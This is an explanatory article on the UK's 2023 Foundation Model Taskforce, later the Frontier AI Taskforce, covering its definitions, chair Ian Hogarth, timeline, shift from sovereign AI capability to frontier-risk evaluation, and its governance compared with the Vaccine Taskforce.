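# The UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023

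## The Taskforce in outline: terms, people and dates

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a team of civil servants and researchers that the British government set up in 2023 to deal with a new and fast-moving kind of artificial intelligence (AI). The government gave it an initial £100 million, at first largely to build Britain's own capability in the technology and to get public services using it. By the autumn it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its second progress report described a narrower mission of building a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Days later, on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, ministers turned it into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute, which they announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

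### Foundation models and frontier AI

A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large and varied body of data and suited to many different uses. *What are Foundation Models?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), explains that one model serves as the base for many applications, which is what the name refers to.

*The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) is a briefing from members of the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. It contrasts models trained to generate text with the AI systems of the previous ten years, which gave highly accurate results on tightly specified tasks in controlled conditions. A text-generating model can respond to questions on all sorts of topics, depending on what was in its training data. Lawrence and colleagues cautioned that its answers are highly plausible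 but not necessarily accurate or reliable.

The usual example of a foundation model is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, though strictly speaking ChatGPT is a product and the foundation model is the program underneath it, such as GPT-4. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the press release of 24 April 2023 that announced the money, listed ChatGPT and its Google rival Bard as if they were foundation models themselves. Two months later, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* referred more exactly to the models that "power" such services.

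Models of this sort that work with text are called large language models, and developers make them in two stages. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that UK government officials wrote in October 2023 for the summit, describes both. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model through millions or billions of documents, and the model predicts each next word. Its guesses are random at first and improve as it sees more text. Most of its core abilities come from this stage, which also uses the great majority of the computing power (or "compute"). In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, to suit it to particular tasks or to make it behave as the developer and its users want. Officials put the total cost of developing the most capable models of 2023 at tens of millions of pounds, and expected it to reach hundreds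 of millions or even billions. This cost is a large part of why only a handful of companies made them.

"Frontier AI" is a narrower term. For the summit, the UK government defined it as highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, that equals or surpasses "today's most advanced models". In October 2023 that chiefly meant the large language models underlying ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic. Which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was still a foundation model in 2023 but was well behind the frontier. Officials also left powerful but specialised systems out of the paper, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because neither can do as wide a range of tasks.

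In practice, frontier AI was nearly the same thing as the most advanced foundation models. But the government's introduction to the summit, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes, described frontier models as "most often foundation models", to leave room for some future technology to qualify too.

Definitions of "frontier AI" differ on whether a model must be dangerous as well as highly capable. The law firm Bristows traces much of the summit's focus to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 research paper by people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations. *Frontier AI Regulation* reserved the term for highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. The government's definition has no such condition. The most capable model of its day might turn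 out to be fairly harmless, however, and a specialised system might be dangerous. The UK government acknowledged the second possibility in its September introduction to the summit, which said that officials could not know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. In November, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) conceded that "frontier AI" was a contested term and included narrow systems with a high potential for harm in the new institute's scope.

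### Why ministers were paying attention

ChatGPT had taken ministers by surprise. Michelle Donelan, the technology minister, later called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's paper on the institute. The AI Council had urged rapid action in December 2022, and Lawrence and colleagues warned in April 2023 that without a national capability, Britain would face a technology gap that would become harder to close. Ministers hoped for economic growth and better public services, but they were also hearing about much larger dangers. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the prime minister met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

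### The department and the form of the body

The Taskforce belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was less than eleven weeks old when the government announced the £100 million. Sunak (2023), in a written statement to Parliament as prime minister, announced the creation of DSIT and three other new or reshaped departments on 7 February 2023. He wrote that the department would turn scientific and technical innovations into practical solutions. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted that DSIT combined parts of two older departments, one for business and energy and one for digital policy and culture. The UK government's *Science, innovation and technology takes top seat at Cabinet table* (2023) lists AI among five "technologies of tomorrow" brought together in the new department, with quantum technology, engineering biology, semiconductors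 and future telecoms. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in its first progress report, put the department's staff at about 1,500 civil servants.

DSIT did not last either, because a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, split its functions between other departments. Dunlop describes this in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an Institute for Government commentary of July 2026. The same reorganisation moved the Taskforce's successor, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office. It also created a new "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. This new body is separate from the 2023 Taskforce and is responsible for driving the government's overall AI strategy, which the earlier one was not.

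The word "taskforce" promises less than it seems to. In British government it means, roughly, a temporary team with one job and no legal powers of its own. There is no official template. Keenan, in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, another Institute for Government commentary from 2026, calls it "a slippery term" and points out that no formal powers necessarily come with the title. The nearest thing to an official definition is older. In an answer that Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, preserves, the minister Douglas Alexander gave three criteria that the government had adopted:

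- members from the wider public sector, voluntary organisations or private companies
- a life of normally less than two years
- a remit focused on a single issue

Alexander contrasted such groups with more formal public bodies, which generally operate under an Act of Parliament, employ their own staff and hold their own budgets. A taskforce has none of these, so in 2023 the Taskforce could ask an AI company to let it examine a model but could not order the company to do so.

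The Taskforce fits the 2003 criteria well. It had an outside chair and outside researchers, dealt with one subject, and lasted well under two years. Alexander mentioned that some task forces become standing bodies when the need for them continues, as this one did. The Taskforce fits rather badly with Keenan's description of a typical task force, which is a group of officials at the centre of government who coordinate the work of several departments under a senior minister. It sat inside one department, had an investor as its chair, and set out to do technical research itself.

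### People

Six names recur in the documents of 2023.

- Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, created DSIT, announced the Taskforce's funding and hosted the summit.
- Michelle Donelan was DSIT's first Secretary of State, a post usually shortened to Technology Secretary.
- Chloe Smith did Donelan's job during the latter's maternity leave, and so was Technology Secretary when the government named the Taskforce's chair.
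- Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor, a founder of the concert company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and co-author of an annual review called the *State of AI* report.
- Matt Clifford, chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, advised ministers on setting up the Taskforce while they looked for a chair, and later became vice-chair of its advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.
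- Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director.

The UK government's biographies *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan* and *Chloe Smith* date Donelan's leave, during which Smith replaced her as minister, from 28 April to 20 July 2023. The leave began four days after the funding announcement, so Donelan launched the Taskforce, Smith was in post when Hogarth took over, and Donelan was back for the renaming and everything after it.

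### Dates

Most of the dates below come from government announcements. The date of Sunak's decision to create the institute comes from Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Sunak creates DSIT. |
| March | The government first announces a taskforce on foundation models, in an update to its foreign and security policy called the Integrated Review Refresh. |
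| 24 April | The UK government announces an initial £100 million for the Taskforce. |
| 18 June | The UK government names Ian Hogarth as chair. |
| 7 September | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first progress report. |
| 26 October | Sunak announces that there will be an AI Safety Institute, by Donelan's account. |
| 30 October | The Frontier AI Taskforce publishes its second progress report. |
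| 1 and 2 November | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park. On the second day the UK government launches the AI Safety Institute, and the Taskforce becomes part of its history. |

In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, the government said that the Taskforce's new name, adopted that month, acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, including systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The Taskforce worked under that name for exactly eight weeks, after more than nineteen under the old one, counting from the funding announcement. Both of its progress reports and most later accounts nevertheless use the new name.

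The government announced the Taskforce in March, its funding in April and its chair in June. The Taskforce dated its own start to the last ten days of June, just after Hogarth's appointment. On 7 September it reported on its first 11 weeks, and on 30 October it described itself as 18 weeks old. The start date matters for judging its speed, since the Taskforce emphasised how much it had managed "from a standing start". This count excludes nearly eight weeks between the funding announcement and the naming of a chair, when Clifford was already advising on how to set the body up. Two months is not long for a government to find a chair, but it is a sizeable share of the Taskforce's short life.

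The Taskforce existed for about half a year, from the funding announcement to the launch of the institute, and its own two progress reports are the main source on what it did in that time. The Taskforce's chair wrote the second (Hogarth, 2023), and the first is also in the chair's voice, so the government website's label of "independent reports" is generous. Hogarth likened them to the updates that start-ups send to their investors, and used both to appeal for recruits. Outside coverage adds little on the basic facts. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), a news report for the trade publication *Civil Service World*, closely follows the government's own account of the change. Information on the number of researchers, their experience and the work they had under way comes mostly from Hogarth.

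## Sovereign capability and safety: how the purpose changed

The Taskforce moved from building British capability to testing private companies' models. Ministers never announced this as a change of policy, so most of the evidence for it is in the wording of successive documents.

### Three meanings of "sovereign capability"

Sovereign capability means a country's ability to build, run or secure a technology without depending wholly on foreign companies. Before the Taskforce existed, the AI Council's draft memo *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (December 2022) urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. The Council argued that American and Chinese firms led the investment, while British start-ups lacked long-term capital and British academics lacked compute. It also expected hostile states to use such models, for instance to find weaknesses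 in software, and thought a country without a cutting-edge model would be more exposed.

"Sovereign capability" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in cost. The most ambitious is a British large language model, trained from scratch and under British control. The Council favoured one in its memo, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who sat on the Council, urged the government to back the idea when she appeared before MPs, Tech Monitor reported. But Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 that a cutting-edge model cost about $100 million to train (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). One model would have used up most of the Taskforce's £100 million, and Hogarth expected companies to be training on billion-dollar clusters of chips the following year.

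Securing compute is a more modest aim, because owning the machines lets a country train or run models at home but doesn't provide the models themselves. The government had already set aside about £900 million for a very large "exascale" supercomputer and a set of machines for AI researchers. This was separate from the Taskforce's money, though the April announcement gave the Taskforce a part in deciding how to use it.

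Sovereign capability can also mean buying AI for public services in a way that builds up British suppliers and keeps British data under British control. The Council wanted the public sector to be an early customer of British-founded and British-owned applied AI companies. Hogarth asked the Lords whether the state should feed sensitive taxpayer records into a system run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or into one it controls itself.

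### From public services to frontier risk

Ministers did not choose between these meanings when they first announced the Taskforce in the government's Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023. They wanted a joint body of government and industry to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and to advise them directly. One of its first jobs would be to present a clear mission, so the Taskforce would partly define its own purpose. The review's passage on the Taskforce does not mention safety.

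The review also applied the "own, collaborate, access" approach to AI. Under this approach, Britain could own an important technology, develop it with partners, or secure access to technology built by others. Reliable access to someone else's model might therefore be enough.

According to the April press release, the Taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" to create openings for British innovators, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The UK government suggested that the technology could speed up diagnosis and free teachers from other work, and cited research that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. The law firm Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) told readers that the Taskforce would develop models "meant to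 rival AI technologies like ChatGPT". The press release does not promise this, though the talk of "sovereign" capabilities and of making Britain a world leader in foundation models encouraged that reading.

Safety was in the April plan too, as a way to encourage adoption. Businesses and the public would use AI if they trusted it to be safe and reliable. Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and promised that the Taskforce would prioritise them. The kind of safety ministers had in mind changed in June, from the kind a hospital would want in a chatbot, such as accurate answers and secure records, to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

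On 24 May, in a minister's written answer to an MP, *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) still described the Taskforce in the terms used in April. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) instead presented the same £100 million as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He also talked about AI in public services, but as a separate part of the plan and without mentioning the Taskforce.

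Six days later the government named Hogarth as chair and made safety research before the summit a key focus for the coming months. It also wanted the Taskforce's research to inform international "guardrails", such as shared safety standards. The government kept some of the older language about seizing opportunities and building British capabilities, but dropped procurement, the pilots and the word "sovereign". The summit probably explains much of the change, since Britain was to host it and had little research of its own to bring.

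On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce reduced its mission to building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". That statement did not mention public services or British industry. The Taskforce said it had changed its name because of "potentially significant frontier risks".

The old name had also covered smaller and freely available models, which a council or hospital could afford to run. The government acknowledged with the new name that the Taskforce now worked mainly on the few most capable systems, and more on their dangers than their uses.

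The formal remit changed more slowly. In the statement to the UK Parliament on 19 September, ministers still listed three jobs: safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and delivering uses of frontier models in the public sector. The AI minister's written answer of 28 September, *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), even put the development and use of foundation models ahead of evaluating their risks. Camrose had been asked how the government was helping the Taskforce to "build safe and reliable frontier AI models", a question that reflected the same misunderstanding as Akin Gump's. He replied that the Taskforce was "not competing with the labs".

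Ministers settled the matter in November. They moved the evaluation work into the AI Safety Institute and kept the work on public services and British capability in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) "as policy functions". The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) quotes that phrase from the government's paper on the institute. In a parliamentary answer from the Taskforce's last weeks or soon after, DSIT said the prime minister had launched the Taskforce in June to build a team that could evaluate risk. The answer left out March and April, as if this had been the purpose from the start.

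Camrose was franker before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Asked whether the emphasis had shifted towards safety, he acknowledged that it had, but thought the shift was more a matter of tone than of substance. That understates how much the Taskforce, at least, had changed.

### The pilots and the British model

The six-month period for launching the first public-service pilots ended on about 24 October, with no clear sign that the Taskforce had launched any. On 13 November, in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) gave MPs examples of new public-sector uses of AI. They included up to £2 million for Oak National Academy to improve AI tools for teachers, a health department project to spot signs of distress in public social media posts, and a virtual recruiter for the Royal Navy. Scully did not credit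 any of them to the Taskforce.

An MP then asked for a table of every new use that the department had identified. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it did not track such uses and had not itself adopted or deployed any AI tools, but was "in the pilot stage at the moment". It seems likely that the promise lapsed when the priorities changed, though that phrase could refer to a small Taskforce pilot.

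Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who led the AI Council's April briefing, told the Lords that a group convened for DSIT had fed proposals into the Taskforce. Some of these would have placed people from the Taskforce with the teams who run government call centres. Meanwhile, according to the National Audit Office, the Cabinet Office's digital office began work in 2023, with DSIT and the Treasury, on a strategy for AI in the public sector.

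The idea of a British model lasted longer, mainly because nobody decided against it. Asked on 12 September whether there would ever be one, Hogarth was not sure that training a frontier model was a good use of taxpayers' money, when the government might adapt an older open model for much less. Hogarth also saw no need to hurry. In November Camrose saw the advantages "in principle" but wanted to wait for evidence. The £900 million for compute, and a further £500 million that ministers had just added, would keep the option open.

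The Lords committee considered three ways to get such a model for government use. Buying one off the shelf was quick and cheap but left the state dependent on the seller. Building one from scratch required the kind of research and development that governments do badly. The committee preferred to commission a model from a developer and run it on secure government machines. According to a report quoted in Fallon's *Public sector use of AI guidance on use of foundation models*, a public rival to GPT-4 was unlikely to bring "significant public value at proportionate cost". Lionel Tarassenko, a machine learning researcher in the House of Lords, called the committee's plan "pointless", according to The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*. By December 2025, though, he was pointing out to ministers that Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had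 launched their own models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

In June 2026, a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £500 million in British AI firms and £1.1 billion in a hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But a committee of MPs worried that owning compute does not guarantee continued access to other countries' best models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The ambiguity of March 2023 also persisted after the Taskforce ended. Pinsent Masons noted that the government had still not published a list of its sovereign capabilities and had cited national security as the reason.

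### The case for a government evaluator

The argument for the Taskforce's new purpose is in its September report and in Hogarth's evidence to the Lords. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave another version on 26 October. It has four premises:

1. The most advanced models may help people to carry out cyber or biological attacks.
2. Somebody therefore has to test what each model can do.
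3. The companies should not be "marking their own homework".
4. A government can acquire the skill to do the testing.

In 2023 the evidence for premise 1 was thin. The Taskforce wrote cautiously that a model that wrote software well "could" increase the threat to cybersecurity. Hogarth's main example, the WannaCry attack that hit the NHS in 2017, was an analogy and did not involve AI. Another new technology, cryptocurrency, had made it practical to hold computers to ransom, and the result was about £90 million of damage and disruption at more than 80 NHS trusts. Neither Hogarth nor the September report gave an example for biology.

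The Lords committee took evidence from security specialists and concluded in February 2024 that language models would at first make existing kinds of attack easier rather than create new ones. It expected minor to moderate harm over the next three years, though "moderate" on the official scale it used allows for up to 200 deaths. Its assessment is now out of date on cyber attacks. The research group Epoch AI (June 2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. By then ministers could tell the Lords that the Taskforce's successor had used Mythos before its release to identify risks.

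Hardly anyone disputed premise 2. Even Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, thought it was in everyone's interest to find out what a model can do before releasing it. It is harder to know how much a test can reveal. The UK government accepted in its November paper that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's abilities or establish that its safeguards worked. It said the institute would not certify any system as "safe". A test that finds a dangerous ability is useful, but if it finds none, the model may still have one that the testers failed to draw out.

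Sunak put premise 3 too strongly. In his October speech, he claimed that "the only people testing the safety of AI" were the organisations developing it. But the Taskforce itself had reported in September that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. Brooks also told the Lords about a public event in Las Vegas that August, where researchers sent hundreds of thousands of messages to AI models to try to provoke unsafe behaviour. The November paper gives a more defensible version of the premise, that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies and outsiders could not verify the results.

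The premise does not assume that the companies are dishonest. Hogarth thought their efforts were earnest, and cited the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 to summarise its safety tests. But a company racing its competitors has a reason to stop testing early, and there was no common standard for what it should test.

All this supports an independent tester, which could just as well be a university or a non-profit. Ministers argued for a government team because, they said, only the state had the secret knowledge needed to assess threats to national security properly. That seems right for weapons, but the argument is much weaker for bias or misinformation, which outsiders can study without secret knowledge. The government was not wholly disinterested either, since Sunak said in the same speech that he hoped leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The Taskforce could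 also test only what the companies agreed to show it.

Premise 4 assumed that government could recruit the expertise it needed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in May that nobody in government could get the technology right, and the Taskforce quoted his remark to reject it. At that point it had spent its money mainly on hiring researchers. Lawrence, who had worked with government for seven years, felt "a little annoyed" to hear that it lacked expertise. The approach succeeded at least in the volume of testing, as a minister reported in December 2025 that the successor body had tested more than 30 frontier models.

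However, Moez Draief of the company Mozilla.ai told the Lords committee that the skills most useful in AI safety are often those people gain by working on commercial models. If so, the ability to test models, which ministers kept as a goal, depended partly on the model-building capability they set aside in June. A country that builds no models can hire testers from elsewhere for a while, as the Taskforce did, but it will find it harder to train its own.

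### Objections at the Lords committee

Hogarth appeared before the Lords committee five days after the renaming. Baroness Harding, a member, asked whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks "rather than catalysing opportunities for the UK". Hogarth replied, "No, not at all", and called it "a sequencing challenge". He said the Taskforce would deal first with national security, where delay could do most harm, and could think properly about opportunities once it had got to grips with that. He had learned from start-ups that a team tends to do nothing if it tries to do everything at once.

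This was a sensible way for a small team to work seven weeks before a summit. It did not last as an answer to Harding, because the Taskforce never reached the second step. Seven weeks later, ministers divided the two jobs between the institute and DSIT's policy officials.

The committee eventually concluded that the government was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It feared that Britain would come to depend on a few overseas technology firms, as the AI Council had warned in December 2022. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed and thought the work remained balanced regardless of the public rhetoric. Her view has some support, since money for AI research and adoption continued in other programmes, though it no longer had much to do with the Taskforce.

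Brooks welcomed the Taskforce's safety work and Hogarth's appointment, but argued that most uses of AI in the economy would need no frontier model, only a small one that an organisation could inspect, adapt and run itself without giving its data to an overseas company. France had just put €40 million into open-source development, and Abu Dhabi had paid for an open model that rivalled GPT-3.5. Brooks wanted Britain to support this kind of work as well as the products of "two, three or maybe four companies" around San Francisco. Stability AI stood to gain from such a policy, but the argument fits the April plan for public services better than the Taskforce's new name does.

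Hogarth answered by discussing the merits of openness. He said that closed models hide their training data, tend to entrench the companies that own them and raise the question of sovereignty. But open models cannot be recalled once released, and criminals had already adapted some image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Hogarth added that companies also release open models for commercial reasons, often to undercut a rival. These are fair points about risk, but they do not settle whether a government body should help a hospital to use a small open model. Hogarth came close to conceding that it might in his closing remarks on adapting an older model.

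Lawrence objected to how the Taskforce was organised. Drawing on research into how firms absorb outside ideas, Lawrence contrasted two ways to bring new technology into an institution. Amazon, Lawrence's former employer, put its machine learning specialists close to the teams with the problem to solve, because otherwise they "deployed things that did not work". The alternative, which the Taskforce followed, is a central group that takes in deep expertise quickly but struggles to spread it.

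This would have been a serious problem for the April version of the Taskforce, whose success depended on call centres, schools and hospitals changing how they worked. It matters less for a team of evaluators, who need scarce expertise in one place but do not need other organisations to change. In that respect, the new purpose suited the body the government had built.

Lawrence also wondered why, if security was the priority, the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The recent American task force dealt only with defence and was under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Lawrence would have started with Britain's intelligence allies, particularly Canada, because the United States could ignore either country on its own. The chair moved on to the budget before Hogarth could respond. Hogarth had already given part of an answer on record, describing the Taskforce as a way to bring AI researchers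 together with the security experts the state already employed. A civil department could also look at harms outside defence, such as bias and manipulation, which the institute later took on. The arrangement has lasted in roughly that form. By December 2025 the institute was working closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory but was part of neither.

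## A "start-up inside government": standing, authority and the chair

The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" in the first line of its first progress report, and again in its second. Unlike an ordinary start-up, which raises its own money, hires whom it likes and closes if it fails, the Taskforce had public money and was part of a government department. It acknowledged in a note at the end of the same report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government".

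The phrase "start-up inside government" described the Taskforce's way of working: a small team, outsiders in senior posts, fast hiring and a narrow goal. In June, ministers had also promised it unusual freedom to make decisions, but there is much less evidence of that freedom than of the way of working.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

When the UK government appointed Hogarth, it announced that the new body would follow the model of the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, "operating with the same agility and delegated authority". Delegated authority is the power to make decisions without approval from a minister or senior official. The announcement did not specify what Hogarth could decide alone or how much he could spend.

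The Vaccine Taskforce bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), ministers created it inside the business department in April 2020 because they worried that the civil service lacked some of the knowledge needed to secure vaccines quickly. Highfield's *How the UK backed vaccine winners* describes its first chair, Kate Bingham, as a venture capitalist who took no pay and reported to the prime minister. By December 2020 Britain was giving people an approved vaccine, before any other country, which helps explain why ministers wanted another such taskforce. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* later singled out the Vaccine Taskforce for praise.

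Bingham had independence, though less than "delegated authority" suggests. The National Audit Office found that she set the strategy and was not accountable to the business or health departments. A civil servant known as the "senior responsible owner" answered for the team's performance. The government settled the details of that person's job only in November 2020, after it had signed at least four of its first five vaccine contracts.

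Bingham could not commit the money herself. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, a panel of four ministers took all the key spending decisions, including every vaccine deal. Research Professional News' *Government had to change rules and establish ministerial panel* reports that the panel had met six times by 8 December 2020. Investments below £150 million went to a new panel of senior officials from across the centre of government, instead of the business department's own committee. The government therefore kept the power to approve spending, but the taskforce could reach the people who held that power much more quickly.

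The reporting lines were also more complicated than the usual account of a chair who answered only to the prime minister. An official's email of May 2020, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Vaccines responsibilities and taskforce* (2025), records that the prime minister appointed Bingham to report to him while giving the Business Secretary the overall ministerial lead on vaccines. A UK government news story from 2020 accordingly describes the team as reporting to the Business Secretary.

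Hogarth's Taskforce copied the visible parts of this arrangement: an unpaid chair from venture capital, a direct line to the prime minister and a home in an existing department. But its job was very different. Bingham's team knew it was looking for a vaccine, though nobody knew whether one would work. Its business case gave any single vaccine a 5% to 10% chance of being safe and effective, so the team bought several. If the chances had been independent, seven vaccines would have given about a 30% chance of at least one success at 5% each, or about 52% at 10% each. An independent regulator then decided which ones worked.

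The AI Taskforce had no such product to buy. It first had to work out what a good test of an AI model would look like, and no regulator was in place to judge whether it had succeeded. It was also in a weaker position with the companies. Vaccine makers wanted the government's orders, and the government made £914 million in advance payments to them before the regulator had approved any vaccine. AI developers were not trying to sell the Taskforce anything. The Taskforce wanted to inspect their products, and that access was much harder to obtain.

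The pandemic emergency also helped the Vaccine Taskforce. In July 2020, with people dying and the economy partly closed, the Treasury agreed to a vaccine programme of £5.2 billion, 52 times the AI Taskforce's initial budget. The most pressing deadline in 2023 was a summit that the government had arranged itself, which made officials hurry but was hardly reason for the Treasury to rewrite its rules.

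### Legal standing and reporting lines

The closest thing the Taskforce had to a constitution is the one-paragraph background note at the end of its first progress report. Almost everything in it is ordinary.

The Taskforce was "functionally a part" of DSIT, so it had no legal identity of its own, and its contracts and employees were the department's. DSIT ministers were accountable to Parliament for it, and they, rather than Hogarth, had to answer MPs' formal questions.

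The accounting officer was Sarah Munby, then DSIT's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant. An accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for whether public spending is lawful, proper and good value. That responsibility covered the Taskforce's spending, so Munby had a strong reason to look closely at what an outside chair wanted to do. If a minister had insisted on spending that she thought failed those tests, she could have asked for the instruction in writing.

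The Taskforce's spending was also subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT's. The department needed the Treasury's permission to spend above set limits, and separate rules covered such things as very high salaries. DSIT would report the costs in its annual accounts, some time after the money was spent. People who left the Taskforce would be subject to the business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict the jobs former officials take outside government.

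None of this amounts to special delegated authority. On paper, the Taskforce had less authority than its model, the Vaccine Taskforce, for which the government had changed the approval process. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the sums were much smaller. The whole £100 million would have fallen below the threshold under which officials, instead of ministers, could approve vaccine investments.

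The unusual part of the note is its last sentence, which had Hogarth report jointly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary. Hogarth recalled at a Lords hearing on 12 September that Sunak had told him, "You report to me and the Secretary of State for DSIT", and had instructed him to build a research team rapidly (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023).

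A line to the prime minister carries considerable influence in Whitehall, though no legal power, because officials who are slow to approve something know that the chair can mention it to Sunak. It also gave the Taskforce some continuity when the Technology Secretary changed within five weeks of the announcement of Hogarth's appointment. The note does not cover what would have happened if Sunak and the Technology Secretary had disagreed. The arrangement also depended heavily on Sunak's interest. Under a less interested prime minister, Hogarth would have been only the part-time chair of a small team in a new department.

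Ordinary rules evidently did slow the Taskforce down. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth looked back on "this vision of a startup inside the government" and left readers to imagine "the difficulties and bureaucracy" the team had overcome. He gave no examples, though they would be the best evidence of how far the Taskforce differed from other parts of DSIT.

### The chair and the director

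Hogarth came to the job as a commentator on AI, through the *State of AI* report, and an investor in the field. He was also a visiting professor at University College London. He told the Lords that he had sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour while building his own company, and had "real scar tissue around monopolies" as a result. That experience was relevant because the job involved dealing with a few very large firms.

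The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) describes Hogarth as a "ministerial direct appointee", someone a minister can choose without an open competition. His first term ran for 18 months from June 2023 and outlasted the Taskforce by more than a year.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, one of the people who run the fund, and continued his "normal business activities" while chairing the taskforce. Bingham, by contrast, stepped back from her full-time role at a venture capital firm for a fixed term, according to the University of Oxford Department of Biochemistry's *Alumna of the Department as head of the Vaccines Task Force*. The government got an experienced, unpaid chair in Hogarth, but he kept investing in technology companies while leading a public body that examined some of them.

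Hogarth was a part-time chair, so the taskforce needed someone else to run the team. In September he announced that Ollie Ilott had joined as director. Ilott had been Deputy Principal Private Secretary in Downing Street, one of the officials who manage the prime minister's work and decide what reaches his desk. Before that, he had led COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office during the pandemic's first year and managed officials working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. Hogarth, who admitted that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'", praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project to build the first atomic bomb.

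The comparison is grand, but it implies a sensible division of labour. Hogarth could persuade researchers to join and talk to company founders as one of them. Ilott knew how to get a post approved, whom to ring at the Treasury and what the prime minister would want to see. Ilott's appointment may have done more than Hogarth's to make the Taskforce fast. In a private start-up, Ilott would have been the chief executive. In the Vaccine Taskforce, his nearest counterpart was the director general, a senior civil servant who was also its senior responsible owner.

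### Progress reports as accountability

Hogarth modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress reports on the updates that start-ups send to their investors. An investor has usually negotiated a right to see the accounts, may sit on the board and can refuse to put in more money. People who read the progress reports on the government's website had no such powers. Parliament and the Treasury had comparable powers, but did not use them through these reports.

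Both reports are upbeat, and they name recruits, partners and advisers. They appeared only seven weeks apart. Most government teams of that size publish far less about themselves. But neither report gives a figure for the Taskforce's spending from its £100 million. Neither mentions the promised public-service pilots, although the second came out just after the deadline for launching them.

The Taskforce also chose its own measure of success, the total years of experience in its research team. Its first report gave the figure and remarked that "if this is our metric for state capacity", the Taskforce had multiplied it more than tenfold. By the second report, in October, the number had risen again, and the Taskforce claimed that "we said we would hold ourselves accountable" by this measure, a firmer commitment than the first report contains. The measure counts the team's experience, not its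 output, so it goes up with every researcher hired, whether or not the team tests anything.

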